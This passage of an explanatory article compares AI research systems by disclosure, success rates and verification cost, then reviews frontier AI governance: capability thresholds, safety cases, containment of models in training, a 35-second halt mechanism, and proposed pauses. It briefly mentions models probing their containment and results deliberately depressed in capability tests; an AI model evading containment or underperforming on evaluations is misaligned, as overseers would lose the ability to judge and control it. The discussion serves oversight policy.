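pAI/MSc relies on models too, but it gives them different starting points. Its literature agent assumes that the paper's central claim is already known and searches for proof of that. It then marks each claim as open, partly known, known, or equivalent to something known. Either of the last two verdicts forces the system to change the claim or to explain how it goes beyond the earlier result.

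The system also limits how much its theory and experiment agents share while they work. In the developers' experience, agents that shared everything early adopted the same framing and blind spots, which weakened both parts of the paper. Limiting what they share is a sensible response to correlated errors, but Abdelmoneum and colleagues report it as an engineering lesson, not a measured result.

### What a laboratory can decide from the records

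The researcher with the idea about slower training already has a hypothesis and needs experiments and a paper. Co-Scientist, as described in *Nature*, doesn't run training experiments, so she can rule it out. pAI/MSc starts from the user's hypothesis, while The AI Scientist normally generates its own ideas within a topic, which would give her less control over the question. A leukaemia laboratory that has cells and equipment but wants new drug candidates would choose Co-Scientist. Neither decision needs a capability score, and a higher score for an underlying model wouldn't change either one.

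Practical conditions can also settle the choice. pAI/MSc is open-source, and Sakana AI has put The AI Scientist's code and generated papers on GitHub. Co-Scientist's full source isn't public, according to Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *Co-Scientist (Google)*. That catalogue already keeps records of this type, with fields for research stages, autonomy and availability. Google DeepMind (2026) offers individual researchers access to Co-Scientist through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. A laboratory that has to inspect the software it uses would therefore be choosing between pAI/MSc and The AI Scientist.

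Abdelmoneum and colleagues also publish typical costs and run times for pAI/MSc. A light draft costs $2 to $10 and takes 15 to 40 minutes. The most expensive single run costs $200 to $600 and takes 4 to 10 hours. That run searches over many proof strategies, and at some stages three models from different developers draft separately and criticise each other's work.

Records go out of date, so each needs a version and a date. In August 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor that grows materials from vapour (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*). The system designed a safer route to a family of very thin materials called MXenes, and the run produced a layered material that shares important structural features with them. The record for that version should list laboratory instruments in the grounding substrate row.

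The researcher most wants to know how likely her paper is to be right, and none of the three records contains that. The AI Scientist's best-known result illustrates the difficulty. Its developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop whose organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the developers hadn't withdrawn it as planned.

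That workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had had the same chance as an average submission, about two would have been accepted, and the chance of at least one acceptance would have been 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. So the result shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it does so as reliably as the people who normally submit there. Lu and colleagues judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

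People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. A user who doesn't do the filtering needs to know how many others. The article's main text explains how the team chose the three papers but doesn't give the number of candidates.

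### A checklist for individual papers

A record describes a system, but a reader judging one of the system's papers needs similar information about the run that produced it. Ding and colleagues turn their survey into a checklist of eight disclosures, each with the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept.

| Disclosure | Minimum evidence | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where people stepped in | List of the points | Hidden human work |
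| Code | Repository that runs | Results nobody can reproduce |
| Random seeds or records of the run | Files that allow a rerun | Results nobody can reproduce |
| Check of novelty | Method, plus a checked sample | Overstated novelty |
| Attempts and selection | Number of attempts and the rule for choosing | Reporting only the best result |
| Strength of the baseline | Source and the effort spent tuning it | Comparison with a weak alternative |
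| Independent reviewer | Evaluator that isn't the generator | A system approving its own work |
| Registered hypotheses | Timestamped registration | Biased choice of problems |

They measured how often developers meet the first five. The most common disclosure, made for 88% of the 24 systems, was where people stepped in. They also propose the last three but did not measure them.

The column for minimum evidence makes the list usable. A link to a repository counts only if the repository includes the environment, scripts and data for a rerun. A record of a run has to contain the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, so a screenshot or a selected excerpt isn't enough. A claim of novelty should come with a list of the sources searched and an independent check of a sample.

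The AI Scientist v2 meets all five measured items, according to the survey's labels. Its developers disclosed the human input and how they selected results, and they released code, prompts and records of runs. But the system checks novelty with an automated literature search, which falls short of the checklist's standard. Ding and colleagues found no system that documents an independently validated novelty check.

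The item on baselines would be the most useful for the paper on slower training. Suppose the system tried 40 settings for the slowdown and compared the best of them with ordinary training at its default setting. The drop from 12% to 9% might then come from the extra tuning. The code, logs and a rerun would still confirm both numbers. A line such as "slowdown: 40 settings tried; baseline: 1" would alert a reviewer to the unequal tuning.

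### What the records leave out

The three records don't rank the systems or show whether research systems are improving. Lu and colleagues do report a trend, but they needed a single score to find it. They ran The AI Scientist with models from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 and graded the papers with their own reviewer. Papers from newer models scored higher, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Papers also scored higher when the system could run more experiments. The reviewer's leniency makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but a consistently lenient grader can still show a trend.

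Most of what goes into a record also comes from the developers. Beneventano and colleagues deal with this by giving each system an evidence tier:

- T1 for peer-reviewed publications
- T2 for preprints with technical artifacts
- T3 for official documentation and repositories
- T4 for announcements and demonstrations that lack reproducible detail

The two *Nature* papers would be T1, and the pAI/MSc report, which comes with its code, would probably be T2. The tier limits how much anyone can responsibly claim about a system, but it doesn't measure how well the system works. In Meng and colleagues' audit, many of the scores The AI Scientist v2 reported failed a rerun, and peer reviewers who assess a description of a system don't normally rerun its results.

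Finally, a record shows how a system's outputs are checked, but not how often they pass. "Laboratory experiments" would be the correct entry for Co-Scientist whether one in two of its hypotheses held up or one in 200.

### Success rates with a named verifier

The obvious remedy is to add the missing rate separately for each artifact and verifier, and the published tests of the three systems allow a first attempt at this.

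| System and artifact | Verifier | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist, papers | Workshop reviewers | 1 of 3 |
| The AI Scientist, papers | Its developers, by main-conference standards | 0 of 3 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs that experts chose from its top 30 | Leukaemia cells in a dish | 3 of 5 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs without earlier preclinical evidence | Leukaemia cells in a dish | 1 of 3 |
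| Co-Scientist, treatments for liver fibrosis | Lab-grown liver tissue | 2 of 3 |
| pAI/MSc, papers | None | No published rate |

These numbers are far too small for a comparison. One success in three is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 91%, and three in five is compatible with a rate between about 15% and 95%. Experts also chose which of Co-Scientist's hypotheses to test in the laboratory, so the rates describe the system and the experts together. That may be the right thing to measure for a laboratory with its own experts.

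A rate also depends on what counts as passing. The one success among the drugs without earlier evidence was KIRA6. It inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while non-leukaemic cells needed 180, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues emphasise. A second leukaemia line needed 144 nanomolar, and two others needed 870 and 1,750, which is more than the non-leukaemic cells needed. KIRA6 therefore passes if it only has to slow the growth of leukaemia cells, but it passes in just one line out of four if it has to do so at a clearly lower dose than affects other cells.

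A drug that works in a cell test may not work in patients. Binimetinib did very well in cell tests, but in an earlier trial it had helped few patients with advanced leukaemia when given alone. Co-Scientist suggested it for a different group, patients who hadn't been treated yet, and only another trial could test whether it helps them.

A more precise estimate would need more runs, about 100 to estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96). A standard pAI/MSc run with a finished PDF costs $10 to $40, so 100 runs would cost $1,000 to $4,000. Checking the papers would be harder. The people who audited research projects for Bai and colleagues averaged 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, 100 papers would take 220 hours, and a paper with new theorems could take much longer.

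The price of checking also affects which system is the better buy. If a user runs a system until one result passes, the expected cost is

cost per verified success = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose system A costs $40 a run and passes 20% of the time, while system B costs $400 and passes 50% of the time.

| Cost of one check | System A, per success | System B, per success |
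| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | $300 | $840 |
| $200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $1,000 | $5,200 | $2,800 |

It makes sense to run the weaker system many times and throw away most of the results when an automatic check is cheap, but the more accurate system is the better choice when an expensive expert has to do the checking. The formula assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and that every run is counted, including those that crashed or were discarded. Leaving out the discarded runs would make a system look cheaper and more reliable than it is.

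Of the studies so far, Meng and colleagues' audit comes closest to this format because it gives a separate pass rate for each check, though it covers few papers. Such rates don't form a single ranking, because passing a workshop review and killing cells in a dish are different achievements, and a system can raise its rate by proposing safer hypotheses. The rates are useful to someone who has already decided which artifact they need and which verifier they would trust.

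### Who decides that a model can automate AI research?

AI companies and legislators also want a way to tell when a company's model can do much of the work of AI research, because such a model could help build stronger models faster than people can test them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High and Critical, for each dangerous capability it tracks. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High for AI research if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for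 several months.

Somebody has to judge whether the evidence meets either definition, because neither is a value on an index. Automated tests give the first indication, and more resource-intensive investigations can follow. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

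A 2026 decision about cybersecurity is an example of this process. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and was rewriting its safety rules. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

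Two features of that decision would be hard to reproduce with a single score. The company acted on the possibility that the model might have the capability, without waiting for confirmation, and the finding applied to one capability in a model that had been given suitable tools. A framework with a separate level for each capability is in effect a capability profile with a threshold for every entry.

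For AI research, companies could use several kinds of evidence, and each has a weakness that research systems have already exposed.

An index could show whether progress is speeding up, as one would expect if models had started to automate AI research. But the detection method that Ho and colleagues tested often raised false alarms. A real speed-up could also have other causes, such as more computing power. And by the time a speed-up appeared in the index, the automation would have been under way for a while.

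A suite of research tasks gives an earlier answer, but mostly about work that a computer can check. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering well but failed at the research question, so a suite of engineering tasks would have made them look close to automating the job.

Staff surveys measure something closer to OpenAI's definition of High, because employees know how the models have changed their work. But employees may misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and they have a stake in the company's plans. Expert judgement can take all of this into account, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

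### Safety cases

Whether it is safe to go on depends on a model's circumstances as well as its capabilities. The same model poses less risk in a closed test environment than with open access to the internet. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of a particular activity is acceptable given the whole situation. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

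In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

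OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, ties the evidence to the stage a model has reached. During research, the company contains models in closed environments. When employees start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour, and on release it adds protection against misuse. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could verify that time limit by timing a shutdown, but not by measuring the model's ability.

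A safety case also has the weaknesses of an artifact contract. A company can complete every document and still be wrong about the risk. The company also writes the argument for its own product, so whether a safety case deserves trust depends on who can reject it.

Outside assessments can also be reduced to one grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader set of evaluations and varied work with external testers. The overall grade would therefore mislead a reader who mainly wants to know which company is best at finding out how dangerous its models are.

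### A wait before a "much stronger" model

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. To apply such a rule, a regulator needs some way to measure a model's strength.

The Epoch index is one candidate. Suppose a law defined "much stronger" as at least 5 points above the model a company already uses for its research. A new model that measured 4 points higher would avoid the wait, even if its true lead were 6. The company could also gain 12 points in three 4-point steps without waiting, unless the law counted from the last model that had been subject to the wait. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the record rises by 2 to 3.5 points in 60 to 90 days, so an error of a few points is as large as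 the progress during the wait.

Companies would also have to run the tests on unreleased models. Changes to the scaffold would go unnoticed, although they made a large difference to GPT-5.4 in Nadgir and colleagues' tests. If the worry is how fast a model can advance AI research, a better scaffold could matter as much as a better model.

OpenAI has suggested perplexity as part of a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next, then

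perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gave the correct next fragment a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. With a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, so lower is better. Unlike most benchmarks, perplexity remains useful once models get good, and a developer can calculate it early in training. But the result depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into fragments, so companies would need a common procedure. Training a model to use tools or reason for longer can also make it a better researcher without making it better at predicting text.

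According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the company's post, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests and hasn't proposed an exact threshold. OpenAI wants the first safety check at a threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the model, which perplexity doesn't measure.

The best argument for a simple threshold is that it limits the discretion of the people who apply it. When evidence is mixed and a competitor is ahead, a company's leaders have strong reasons to read the evidence favourably, and OpenAI's framework lets its leadership reject the advisory group's recommendation. A number that everyone agreed on in advance leaves less room for a favourable reading. Each company also knows what its rivals have to do, which matters because a company that slows down alone may lose ground. A careful expert assessment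 that takes months and persuades nobody outside the company offers neither advantage.

The argument against a cutoff score is that it can be a poor measure of the risk a model poses in use. A model just below the cutoff may be dangerous in a good scaffold with weak containment, and one well above it may be safe to use for another month under close supervision. Companies would also have a reason to keep the score down, for instance by working less hard to get good results from a model in tests than they do in actual use.

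Both arguments are much weaker if the score can start a review but never end one. The threshold could then be low, because a false alarm would only take up time, while a missed danger might be far worse. But models are improving so quickly that every frontier model would soon exceed a low threshold. OpenAI's September proposal would already require safety documentation before any frontier run continues, whatever the model scores. The dispute then becomes who checks the documents, rather than how to measure capability. Amodei's plan includes outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, and it also wants countries to adopt compatible ways of measuring capabilities.
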